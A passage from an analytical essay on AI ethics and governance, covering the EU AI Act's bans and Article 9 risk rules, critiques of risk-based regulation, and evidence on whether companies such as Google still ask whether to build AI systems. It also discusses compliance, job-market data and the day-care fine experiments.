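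Mitigation can matter in a similar way under the ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of software that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically count as exploiting them. But it should count if the organisation knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and takes no appropriate corrective measures. The other conditions of the ban must also hold, including that the system materially distorts people's behaviour, which the welfare score probably doesn't do.

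The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended for either purpose. If such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of a general image generator, the provider breaks the law only if the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters, training the model to refuse, and ways of detecting abuse. Whether a model is legal can therefore depend on its safeguards. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the new bans. It may therefore take some time before providers know what counts as adequate.

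A practice that Article 5 allows may still be unlawful under other rules, such as the EU's data protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Acceptable risk under Article 9

If the welfare tool avoids the bans, it will probably count as high-risk, because it helps a public authority decide who gets benefits. Article 9 then requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the tool exists. The provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the tool) must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and test the tool against measures and thresholds set beforehand. It must also ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

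If no measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the provider cannot meet the requirement in Article 9 and so cannot lawfully sell the tool. But Article 9 gives no figure for what is acceptable and does not specify who judges. In practice the provider will usually make the first judgement, and it has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable.

The third paragraph of Article 9 also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. This includes a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, but not the objection that a welfare office should not rank its applicants by suspicion, because no redesign of the score would answer that objection. A provider could therefore comply fully with Article 9 without ever considering it. Any legal answer would have to come from Article 5 or another statute.

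Lawyers have mostly argued about how to judge acceptability. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written before the final text, called the Commission's draft approach unworkable and recommended letting providers weigh costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement by the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests using the legal principles of precaution and proportionality to interpret "acceptable". Either approach would make a provider's judgement easier to check but would still leave out the objections that the third paragraph excludes.

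In late 2026 the EU's bans are in force, but providers do not yet have to comply with Article 9, which contains the main EU rules for managing the risk of permitted systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the article because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not change its wording. It was due to apply from August 2026, and will now apply to systems such as the welfare tool from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Public authorities get longer for older systems, so if the office starts using the tool before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until August 2030.

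### Does risk regulation assume that people will use the technology?

The American law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation tends to fix problems with a technology so that people can use it, and often leaves out the possibility that using it may be inappropriate. She adds that risk regulation works best for quantifiable harms and can make policy decisions look like technical ones.

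The third paragraph of Article 9 fits this argument because it covers only risks that a provider can do something about. The welfare office's threshold fits the point about policy decisions because this software setting determines how many needless investigations the office will accept to catch one more wrongful claim.

Kaminski describes a tendency of risk regulation to take adoption for granted. Article 5 and NIST's go/no-go decision are evidence that it does not always do so, but a few exceptions do not refute a tendency. The older bans in Article 5 are also an odd example of risk management, because they do not let a provider argue that its own social scoring system is low-risk.

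Drug regulation is a better counterexample, because regulators weigh risks against benefits and still refuse some drugs. This suggests that thinking in terms of risk matters less than who can refuse and who has to prove the case. A drug company needs permission from an outside authority before it can sell a drug, while NIST leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the system.

Voluntary codes often share the assumption that Kaminski finds in regulation. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) reports a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, who found that prominent codes treat AI as inevitable, leaving society to choose only between controlling it and letting it spread unregulated. Alpsancar points out that this fits badly with the same codes' promise to design AI around human values. If designers really have choices, they can also choose to drop a business model.

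*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) criticises the related reasoning on which many ethics initiatives seem to be based, that harm comes from poor design, and poor design from too little thought about ethics, so better design will solve the problem. Mittelstadt argues that AI inherits the political and ethical disputes of the fields where it is used, and that good design cannot settle such long-standing disputes. Treating them as design flaws leaves them to technical experts and outside democratic control. Meanwhile, the legitimacy of particular applications, and of the business interests behind them, goes largely unquestioned.

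This could happen at the welfare office. If staff report the gap between 10 and 20 per cent as a bug, an engineer moves the threshold, and nobody outside the team hears that the office has traded 60 wrongful claims for 360 investigations. If they report it as a question of policy, elected councillors might debate it, and one of them might ask why the office scores people at all. But the criticism does not apply to every fault. If the software reads an empty income field as zero, someone should simply repair it.

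### Can anyone separate the technical from the ethical?

One could object that the two questions were never separate, because technical work involves many normative judgements, meaning judgements about what ought to happen. Alpsancar argues that writing ethical rules, designing systems to follow them and checking that they do all require ethical reflection. Mittelstadt similarly argues that developers must make a normative decision at each stage of turning a principle into a design requirement, and that agreement on the principle does not justify those decisions. For example, everyone in the welfare office may believe in fairness and still disagree about the threshold.

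This is a good objection to the idea that engineers answer the how question with facts while ethicists answer the whether question with values. But even if both are ethical questions, only the whether question includes the option of having no tool. People can argue about the ethics of thresholds for months and never consider that option. To find out which question an office is asking, it helps to know what test result would make it stop and who has the authority to stop it.

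The distinction is still unclear in some cases. If the team keeps raising the threshold, the tool will eventually flag nobody, and the office will have given up scoring without ever deciding to. If the office replaces the score with random checks, it abandons the software, but it could also be mitigating its wider practice of investigating claims, depending on what people mean by "the system". Where the law permits an image generator only with adequate safeguards, engineers who build the safeguards are also deciding whether the company may sell it.

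The two questions are most alike when someone has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. A manager who is free to judge that 930 needless investigations are too many can also reject the tool.

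## Has AI ethics work moved away from the question?

Critics say it has become normal in AI ethics for managers with the authority to reject a system never to consider doing so. Because this is a claim about change, the evidence should measure the same thing on at least two dates. Most of the evidence people cite does not. It comes from values statements, toolkits, job advertisements and company policies, which vary considerably in how much they can show.

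### Values statements

The study that critics of corporate ethics codes often rely on is by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a 2019 conference paper. It examines seven public statements about the ethics of AI, the oldest from December 2015 and the newest from May 2018. They came from:

- OpenAI, then a non-profit research company
- the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft
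- a group of academics in Montreal
- the human rights organisations behind the Toronto Declaration
- the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former technology workers
- a research community concerned with fairness in machine learning
- Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

Greene and colleagues used frame analysis to examine what the statements emphasise and leave out, and therefore what they make seem like common sense. One of them annotated the statements and grouped the passages into themes, which the other two reviewed.

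Greene and colleagues call one of the themes "better building". The statements treat AI as inevitable, so the only ethical task left is to design it well, and "no statement offers 'not building' as an alternative". The Montreal group, for example, asked whether a machine should be allowed to kill an animal or run a slaughterhouse, but the principles that followed were about designing AI to serve social goods and left out the slaughterhouse question. Axon's chief executive said it would be naive and counterproductive to keep new technologies from the police, and made clear that the company's ethics board could not veto its plans.

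The Toronto Declaration came closest to an exception. It asked private companies to consider not deploying a system if the risk of violating people's rights was too high or impossible to mitigate. This makes refusal a last resort when mitigation has failed. A company could follow the advice without ever asking whether the system's purpose was acceptable.

The finding is a little too strong. The Partnership on AI committed to opposing technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights, which Greene and colleagues call a red line. The commitment is vague, but a promise to oppose the development of certain systems does answer whether those systems should be built. Seven statements are also a small sample, chosen for their prominence and written mostly by technologists and technology firms. Weeks after the period they studied, Google published a list of AI applications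 it would not pursue.

Even if we accept Greene and colleagues' finding in full, it fits badly with the idea of a shift. It covers a single point in time and concerns some of the first statements of the organised movement for ethical AI. If those statements already left out the option of not building, the movement did not stop asking the question later, because it had never really asked it.

Critics could reply that the shift happened earlier, when companies and expert bodies took over a discussion that outsiders had started. Some evidence supports this. In 2017 and 2018, after researchers showed that face recognition worked poorly on darker skin, Microsoft promoted its efforts to improve accuracy as a form of inclusion. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked instead who would benefit from a system that reliably identifies Black people. Greene and colleagues worry that companies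 hear such criticism and turn it into something the critics would not recognise.

However, Hassein and Microsoft were asking their different questions at about the same time. This example suggests that the people with the power to build were never the ones asking whether to build, rather than that they stopped asking. Weizenbaum asked the question in 1976, but that is no better a starting point, because he was an academic critic and nobody then had a corporate ethics job whose work we could compare with today's.

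### Toolkits

Toolkits are closer to everyday work than values statements are. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found a mismatch between the work the toolkits describe and the support they provide. In particular, they gave little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation.

A toolkit's lack of advice on persuading senior colleagues matters more for the question of whether to build a product than for how to build it. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool gives women lower scores can often start fixing it without asking permission. To get the tool dropped, the engineer has to persuade someone senior, who may have already promised it to a customer. Without advice on how to do that, a toolkit is most useful to people whose conclusions suit the firm.

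However, this study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the field has changed. Comparing the reviews by Morley and colleagues and by Kuehnert and colleagues doesn't establish a trend either, because they divided development into different stages and chose their tools by different rules. But the tools were already unevenly spread across the stages of development in 2019, so the neglect of early decisions is not new.

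### Job advertisements

Researchers can track change by counting job advertisements each year. The largest shift appears in figures from Deb Donig, a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, a New York organisation for people who work on responsible technology. Her paper *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that ethics positions fell from 58 per cent of responsible technology jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance and regulation grew to 66 per cent. She interprets this as a retreat from asking what kind of AI systems to build, and why, toward implementing requirements that are already fixed.

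Only this evidence seems to show the shift directly and on a large scale, so what was counted is worth checking.

The figures are shares of a total that may have changed, so the number of ethics jobs could have risen even as their share fell from 58 to 8 per cent. If there were 100 responsible-technology jobs in 2021 and 1,000 in 2025, for example, the number of ethics jobs would have risen from 58 to 80. It would have fallen only if the total grew less than about sevenfold. Sevenfold growth in four years would be a lot, so the number may well have fallen. But Donig's article gives no counts to support her claim that the field has "largely evaporated".

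It also doesn't explain how Donig collected or sorted the jobs. In *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*, she says her research draws on interviews and more than 5,700 job postings, and in *The Responsible Tech Skills Paradox* she mentions data scraped from job boards. The source matters because a job board's operators can change what they list, which would change the shares even if employers were hiring exactly as before.

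The categories are a bigger problem, because Donig draws them differently in different articles. The article with the 58 per cent figure counts AI ethicists, diversity specialists and algorithmic auditors, who test systems for bias and other faults, as holding ethics positions. But *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* treats running bias tests as technical work. *From Principles to Frameworks to Professionalization* lists "Algorithmic Bias Analyst" as a technical job and puts compliance in its own category, whereas the 66 per cent figure combines technical and compliance work. The same auditor could therefore belong to the group that shrank or the group that grew. If Donig sorted such jobs differently in 2021 and 2025, part of the decline is just relabelling.

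An auditor who tests a hiring tool for bias is usually asking how to build it rather than whether to, however the work is categorised. So even the 58 per cent figure for 2021 does not measure how many people asked whether to build something.

Donig is also critical of the earlier ethics jobs. She writes that some people in the industry call certain posts "ethics theater". Someone with a title such as "AI Ethics Lead" might report to the marketing department and write guidelines that engineers could easily ignore. She says the new professionalism corrects for a period of lofty statements, "perhaps overcorrecting". If she is right about those posts, some of the lost jobs were ethics washing, and losing them did little harm to ethical deliberation.

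Her more worrying claim is that the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary advisory ones, with no power over how a company builds its systems. She gives no figures for this, but authority matters more here than the number of people with "ethics" in their title, because a permanent employee who can stop a launch has more influence over whether a product gets built than ten consultants who cannot.

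Two larger studies of job advertisements found growth rather than the collapse Donig found. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, searched 4,457,851 American advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, using 30 keywords for ethics skills and 58 for governance skills. The share of advertisements asking for such skills rose from about 6 per cent in 2018 to about 10 per cent in 2023. The number of AI jobs fell sharply in 2023, but those asking for these skills fell less than the rest. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, looked at 22 countries and found that the share of AI job advertisements with phrases such as "responsible AI" rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9 per cent in 2025.

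| Source | What was counted | Out of | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donig | Ethics positions | Jobs in responsible technology | 58% (2021) | 8% (2025) |
| Wiese and colleagues | Requests for ethics or governance skills | AI jobs in the United States | About 6% (2018) | About 10% (2023) |
| Hiring Lab | Phrases such as "responsible AI" | AI jobs in 22 countries | Nearly 0% (2019) | 0.9% (2025) |

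These results are compatible, because ethics specialists could become a smaller part of the responsible-technology field while more and more engineers have to know something about ethics. The gap between 10 per cent and 0.9 per cent also shows how much the figures depend on the choice of words.

One finding from Wiese and colleagues does not fit well with Donig's account. From 2021 onwards, employers asked for ethics skills slightly more often than for governance skills such as compliance and risk management, reversing the earlier pattern. But the data stop in 2023, and the ethics keywords include fairness, privacy, bias and mitigation, nearly all of which concern how to build a system rather than whether to build it. An advertisement for a data scientist who knows privacy law could count as an ethics job, and Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate specialists from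 people for whom ethics is a minor duty.

They also point out a limit of all three sources. Earlier research suggests that an ethicist inside a company needs bravery, which employers are unlikely to list in a job advertisement. A count of advertised skills will therefore tend to miss the abilities needed to argue against building a product.

The growth in compliance work itself is easier to believe because several sources support it. APMdigest's *AI Skills Now Pervasive for Tech Jobs* reports that a study by a group of large technology companies listed "AI Risk & Governance Specialist" among the fastest-growing technology jobs. Trust and safety, the work of dealing with abuse on online platforms, seems to be changing in a similar way. A paper summarised by Stanford CIS, a law centre at Stanford University, argues that this field is moving toward compliance, although it appears to be collapsing.

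It is less clear that laws caused the hiring. Hiring Lab found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI regulation and how often its employers mention responsible AI in job advertisements, and suggests that companies may care as much about their reputation as about regulation. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence against a legal cause, because multinational firms often publish the same advertisement in several countries and may be hiring to meet the rules of only one.

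### Google's list of refusals

Google's principles are better evidence of change, because we can compare what the same company promised at two dates.

In 2018 Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it published a set of principles. A version of Google's *AI Principles* lists four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

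- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The list was less strict than it looks. Google allowed itself to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The surveillance item depended on what counted as an accepted norm, and Google said the list might evolve. The promise on weapons was the clearest of the four. Even so, Google used the list to answer publicly whether it should build certain kinds of AI, before anyone had proposed a particular product.

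Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed that promise in February 2025. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, explaining that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

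Google did not entirely stop asking whether to build something. It said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. In one respect this could mean more deliberation than before, because someone has to consider each case, and perhaps refuse it, instead of relying on a fixed list that settles the answer in advance.

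Nobody outside Google can tell whether this happens. Under the old list, an employee or journalist who learned that Google was designing a weapon could show that it had broken a promise. Under the new test, Google can answer that it judged the benefits to outweigh the risks. The company also says it will consider whether a customer needs custom development or only widely available technology. That difference is relevant, but taking it into account makes it easier to approve military uses of a general model Google has already built.

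Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews products before launch. Reviewers evaluate whether the safety guardrails adequately mitigate the risks or whether the product needs additional protections. These are questions about how to build the product, and the description does not mention that Google might decide against it. However, the report also says that a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, so the forum can presumably refuse a release.

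The question of military use returned in April 2026, when Google announced a contract to provide AI for classified work at the Pentagon. Under the main terms described in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies have signed similar contracts.

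The wording of the exception shows how a refusal can become a condition. In 2018 Google said it would not design or deploy weapons. Under the contract, autonomous weapons are acceptable with enough human oversight, so the question becomes how much oversight is enough. Still, it isn't certain that the old list would have ruled out the contract. A general-purpose model's main purpose is not to serve as a weapon, although the list also covered technologies whose implementation directly facilitates injury.

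Some employees thought Google should not have signed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's military work with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which her objections go well beyond the military contracts. She had joined to work on routing power through electricity grids and no longer believed that the company's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to 王. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

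Alex Turner, another former DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the agreement from inside the company. He reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, insisted afterwards that the principles "haven't changed". Google announced in 2025 that it was updating the principles, so Hassabis may have meant the values behind them.

These accounts come from people who disagreed with Google strongly enough to leave, so they are not a neutral record of how it made the decision. But they do show that people who build AI still ask whether they should build it. In 2018 their objections helped to end a contract and produce a list of things Google would refuse to do. In 2026 the company signed despite objections.

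Google's case therefore supports the claim that something has changed, at least at one very large company. It gives less support to the usual explanation. Google's reasons for dropping the list were mostly the spread of the technology and international competition. Another reason, the arrival of common standards, does fit the idea that compliance can replace a company's own judgement. But a company that wanted military contracts would have had a motive to drop the list even without them.

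### Signs that people still ask

Some evidence suggests that legislators and companies still ask whether a system should be built. EU legislators decided that certain uses of AI, including social scoring, should not exist, and banned them. Companies sometimes refuse work publicly, as Google did when it let the Maven contract lapse. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recalls that decision in criticising the later change to Google's principles. Donig, drawing on her research into companies such as Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM, writes that organisations with a genuine commitment to ethics give their ethics staff the authority to refuse profitable but potentially harmful applications. Her research relied at least partly on papers that the companies published about themselves.

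Jobs for generalists also still exist. All Tech Is Human's *New Careers in Responsible Tech This Week* lists an IKEA vacancy for a "Digital Ethicist" who would critically assess the impact of digital technologies on society and the environment. The successful candidate would advise colleagues, who presumably would not have to follow the advice. Organisations also abandon AI projects, though that alone does not show whether ethics played a part.

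### What would show a shift

None of these sources measures how often an organisation seriously considers saying no to a proposed system, and job figures can be a poor guide to it. For example, a hypothetical firm employs one ethicist in 2021, reviews 20 proposals for AI systems and rejects two of them on ethical grounds. By 2025 it has added nine compliance officers to the team, and it reviews 200 proposals and rejects 20. Ethics jobs have fallen from 100 per cent of the team to 10 per cent, but the firm rejects one proposal in ten in both years.

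The figures could also mislead in the other direction. A second firm might hire five more ethicists and never let them reject anything. To tell these firms apart, researchers would need several years of records from each, showing what staff proposed, who could reject it, what they decided and why. They would also have to allow for changes in the quality of proposals, since a firm that receives better ideas should reject fewer of them. Companies have little reason to publish such records, especially when the rejected product would have embarrassed them.

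For now, there is better evidence that AI ethics' official documents and tools seldom asked whether to build something than that the field has stopped asking. Compliance work has probably grown, and Google has withdrawn a public commitment, but neither fact shows a general decline in deliberation. Most of the critics' complaint doesn't depend on such a decline, because if companies rarely consider not building a product, that is a problem whether or not they considered it more often in 2015.

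## The argument that compliance crowds out the question

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) argued early and forcefully for the crowding-out claim in their essay *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They thought that efforts by researchers and companies to define fairness mathematically had narrowed the imagination of lawyers and journalists as well as engineers.

They see three problems with the focus on bias. First, bias comes from society, so a technical fix doesn't address its causes. Second, a successful fix can do harm. Like Nabil Hassein, they worry that making face recognition work better on women of colour makes these women easier to surveil. Third, and most dangerous in their view, the effort to fix bias draws attention away from larger questions.

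They also suggest that companies benefit from the debate about bias. A company that admits its system is biased makes a "strategic concession" that understates the challenge. Because technology cannot remove bias entirely, the company always has more to repair and can present each improvement as a victory. Powles and Nissenbaum conclude that the preoccupation with repairing bias "denies us the possibility of asking" whether anyone should build these systems at all.

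Taken literally, this is too strong, since they ask the question themselves. It is more plausible that organisations doing a lot of mitigation and compliance work ask it less often or less seriously than they otherwise would. The essay argues for this without data. Combined with later research on companies and some older experiments, it gives an argument with six premises:

1. Asking how to fix a system presupposes that the system will exist.
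2. Staff, time and attention are limited, and measurable tasks win them.
3. Compliance rules change what people think they are deciding.
4. Ethical review comes after the organisation has spent money, so refusal is costly.
5. Completed mitigation makes a system look legitimate.
6. The people who do the ethics work cannot refuse.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how routine ethics work could push aside the question of whether to build a product, and premises 4 to 6 explain why nobody raises it again. The argument could still hold if one or two premises were false. But it fails unless the ethics work itself keeps people from asking the question, and most of the premises could be true even if the work had no such effect.

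### 1. Fixing a system presupposes that it will exist

When the welfare office meets to discuss how to lower the false alarm rate in group B, it takes for granted that it will keep scoring applicants. Nobody has to defend the scoring, because it is not on the agenda. Jobs can depend on the same assumption, since an engineer employed to remove bias from the score would lose that job if the office stopped scoring.

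A talk at a software conference shows how natural this framing has become. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), Clara Higuera, who leads responsible AI at the bank BBVA, argued that many AI risks are fundamentally engineering challenges rather than purely matters of governance or policy. Her argument is useful for engineers who would otherwise leave the risks to lawyers. But an engineering challenge is something to solve, so treating a risk as one leaves little room to conclude that the bank should not have the system.

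But the presupposition can be hypothetical. An engineer who works out how a bridge could carry heavy lorries has not agreed to build it, and may find that no affordable design would be safe. People who set out to fix an AI system can reach the same kind of conclusion. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Several gave an example of an ethical problem where the solution was to leave AI out of the feature rather than correct the model.

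So the premise is true mostly by definition, and it does not show that people who ask one question stop asking the other.

### 2. Measurable tasks win the staff and the time

Lowering a false alarm rate from 20 to 10 per cent gives the welfare office's team a result to report at the end of the quarter. Discussing whether to score applicants at all might take months and leave the team with nothing to launch. A manager who has to show progress will probably fund work on the false alarm rate.

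Ali and colleagues found plenty of this pressure. Companies steered their teams by "North Star" metrics, headline figures such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee said that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no clear answer, and what fairness required was partly a philosophical question. But an engineer who is given a target score can stop thinking about fairness after reaching it.

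The burden of proof was also uneven. A doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money if it didn't slow its product down than if it did. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on.

In these accounts, companies put measurable goals ahead of unmeasured ones, but the measurable goals were commercial. Ethics staff also struggled to get resources for mitigation, such as money to relabel a faulty dataset or time for a fairness evaluation. A company like this neglects the question of how to build a product as well as whether to build it.

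Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) provide more direct support in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had in the previous three years. The interviewees had little authority over products, but could sometimes get one changed by arguing that regulation called for the change or that it would improve the product. These arguments did not work for ethical concerns unrelated to compliance or quality. The paper's title adapts "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release, to describe ethics reduced to what fits the company's existing priorities.

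However, a company's staff and time aren't fixed. Suppose an ethics team has 100 hours a month and spends ten of them discussing whether to go ahead with proposed products. A new law then requires 60 hours of documentation. The discussions will probably suffer if the company hires nobody, but if it hires someone to do the documentation, the team keeps its ten hours and may learn something worth discussing from the new colleague. Less compliance also probably wouldn't have helped the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, because regulation was one of the few arguments that worked for them.

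### 3. Compliance changes what people think they are deciding

*Ethical fading* happens when people lose sight of the moral side of a decision because they are concentrating on something else, such as a sales target. City Ethics' *Blind Spots III*, which discusses a book by the management scholars Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, includes compliance systems among the causes. Ethical fading doesn't require cynicism, since a manager at the welfare office who asks only whether the team has completed its risk assessment may sincerely believe that nothing else needs to be decided.

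*Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) provides the main evidence. It reports three studies of dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. In one simulated scenario, participants decided whether to carry out an expensive clean-up, and some faced a penalty if they didn't. In the first two studies, people facing a weak penalty cooperated less than people facing none. The second study suggested that this was because the penalty led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one.

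Tenbrunsel and Messick explained this in two steps. People first infer from a penalty what kind of decision they are facing. That then affects what they take into account, including whether they consider the size of the penalty at all. Someone who sees the decision as a business one compares a small fine with the cost of the clean-up and pays the fine. The third study supported the second step.

Tenbrunsel applied the idea to compliance programmes in a talk reported in City Ethics' *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*. In her view, these programmes too often focus on the standards rather than the objectives behind them.

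#### The day-care fines

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a small penalty outside the laboratory, in a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents ten shekels per child, then about $2.70, for arriving ten or more minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

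Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives the number of late pickups per centre per week:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after they abolished it. The popular explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a service, so parents could buy extra time with a clear conscience. Gneezy and Rustichini also developed an explanation based on information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often; perhaps the centre would exclude the child. They inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they remembered this when it ended.

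If the fine worked as a price, a rule can weaken the conscience of people at AI companies. If parents instead learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them, a rule can weaken a company's fear of the consequences, as when a company that worried about lawsuits learns that an audit is the most anyone will demand.

Fines don't always backfire. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the success to the way the town introduced the fine. Parents helped design it, and the town emphasised the trouble that lateness caused for staff. The fine also rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres had the fine, so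 there was no comparison group, and something else may have contributed to the fall. Later survey experiments also found that fines reduced lateness, but participants only imagined being such parents and might behave differently in real life.

#### From parents to product teams

These experiments show that a rule can change how people understand a decision, as the critics' argument requires. The results may not apply directly to product teams, for several reasons.

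Both experiments that found harm used small penalties. By Tenbrunsel and Messick's reasoning, a person who sees the choice as a business decision may comply if the penalty is large enough. Yet Notre Dame Business' *Why Good People Do Bad Things* reports that this research made Tenbrunsel sceptical that government regulation could prevent another collapse like Lehman Brothers'. Studies of weak penalties offer only limited support for that view.

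The experiments also measured whether people followed a rule or agreement, not whether they questioned the activity it governed. Parents in Haifa, for example, did not have to consider whether their child should be in day care at all. Similarly, a product team could follow every rule and still have stopped asking whether its product should exist.

A rule can only displace a habit that people already have. Most parents in Haifa came on time before the fine. Many AI teams may never have had a comparable habit of considering whether to refuse a project, since the prominent values statements of 2015 to 2018 hardly mentioned refusal.

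The French town, which gave parents the reason along with the rule, may offer the most useful lesson. An AI assessment could likewise require the team to explain why the system should exist before reporting its error rates. Research on companies' compliance and values programmes is closer to product teams' situation than either day-care study.

### 4. Review comes after the money

Suppose the hiring software costs its supplier €1 million to develop and should bring in €1.2 million. If the supplier refuses to build it at the proposal stage, it gives up €200,000 in expected profit. Once it has spent €900,000, finishing the software costs only another €100,000, so refusing means giving up €1.1 million. Refusal is then more than five times as expensive as it was at the proposal stage, even for a manager who ignores past spending. Managers also often continue bad projects because they don't want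 to waste what they have already spent, and by then the supplier may have promised the software to customers.

Late ethics review seems to be common. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, shortly before its release. Any serious objection then led to a scramble before the launch date, which senior managers had set partly to beat investors' expectations. A former employee of a large technology company said that nobody was hostile to ethical concerns, but teams felt they had no time for them.

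The strategies ethics staff use may make this worse. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these staff tried to make their work routine by building it into documentation, reusable tools and the process for releasing products. A release process is a sensible place for a check because every product must go through it, but rejecting a product is also hardest at that stage.

But compliance rules can move the review earlier. A few interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said their companies had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment found a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Most interviewees who mentioned this process approved of it. The formal requirement created an early chance to refuse a product, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict.

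An early review can't replace a later one, because some reasons to stop appear only in testing. The welfare office could not have known before building its tool whether the scores would work better than random checks. The lateness of review is a good reason to change the timetable, but little reason to do less compliance work.

### 5. Completed mitigation makes a system look legitimate

A company engages in ethics washing when it publishes fairness principles and then releases exactly the product it had planned. The term does not apply to a company that halves its product's false alarms, because that company has changed the product.

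The critics' premise applies to both companies, because even honest mitigation can shield a system from scrutiny. After the repair, the welfare office can truthfully tell councillors that the false alarm rate is the same for both groups. A councillor who was worried about discrimination may then feel that someone has taken care of the ethics, although nobody has defended scoring applicants. Powles and Nissenbaum describe this problem when they complain that companies can claim greater fairness as a victory while only redistributing the harm.

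Ali and colleagues use the sociological term *decoupling* for the gap between an organisation's formal policies and what happens in practice. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it even though it does little to achieve its purpose. Ali and colleagues expect AI ethics to be prone to the second problem, because fairness is hard to measure and has little to do with the company's main business. This explanation is less cynical than the charge of ethics washing, since everyone involved can be sincere.

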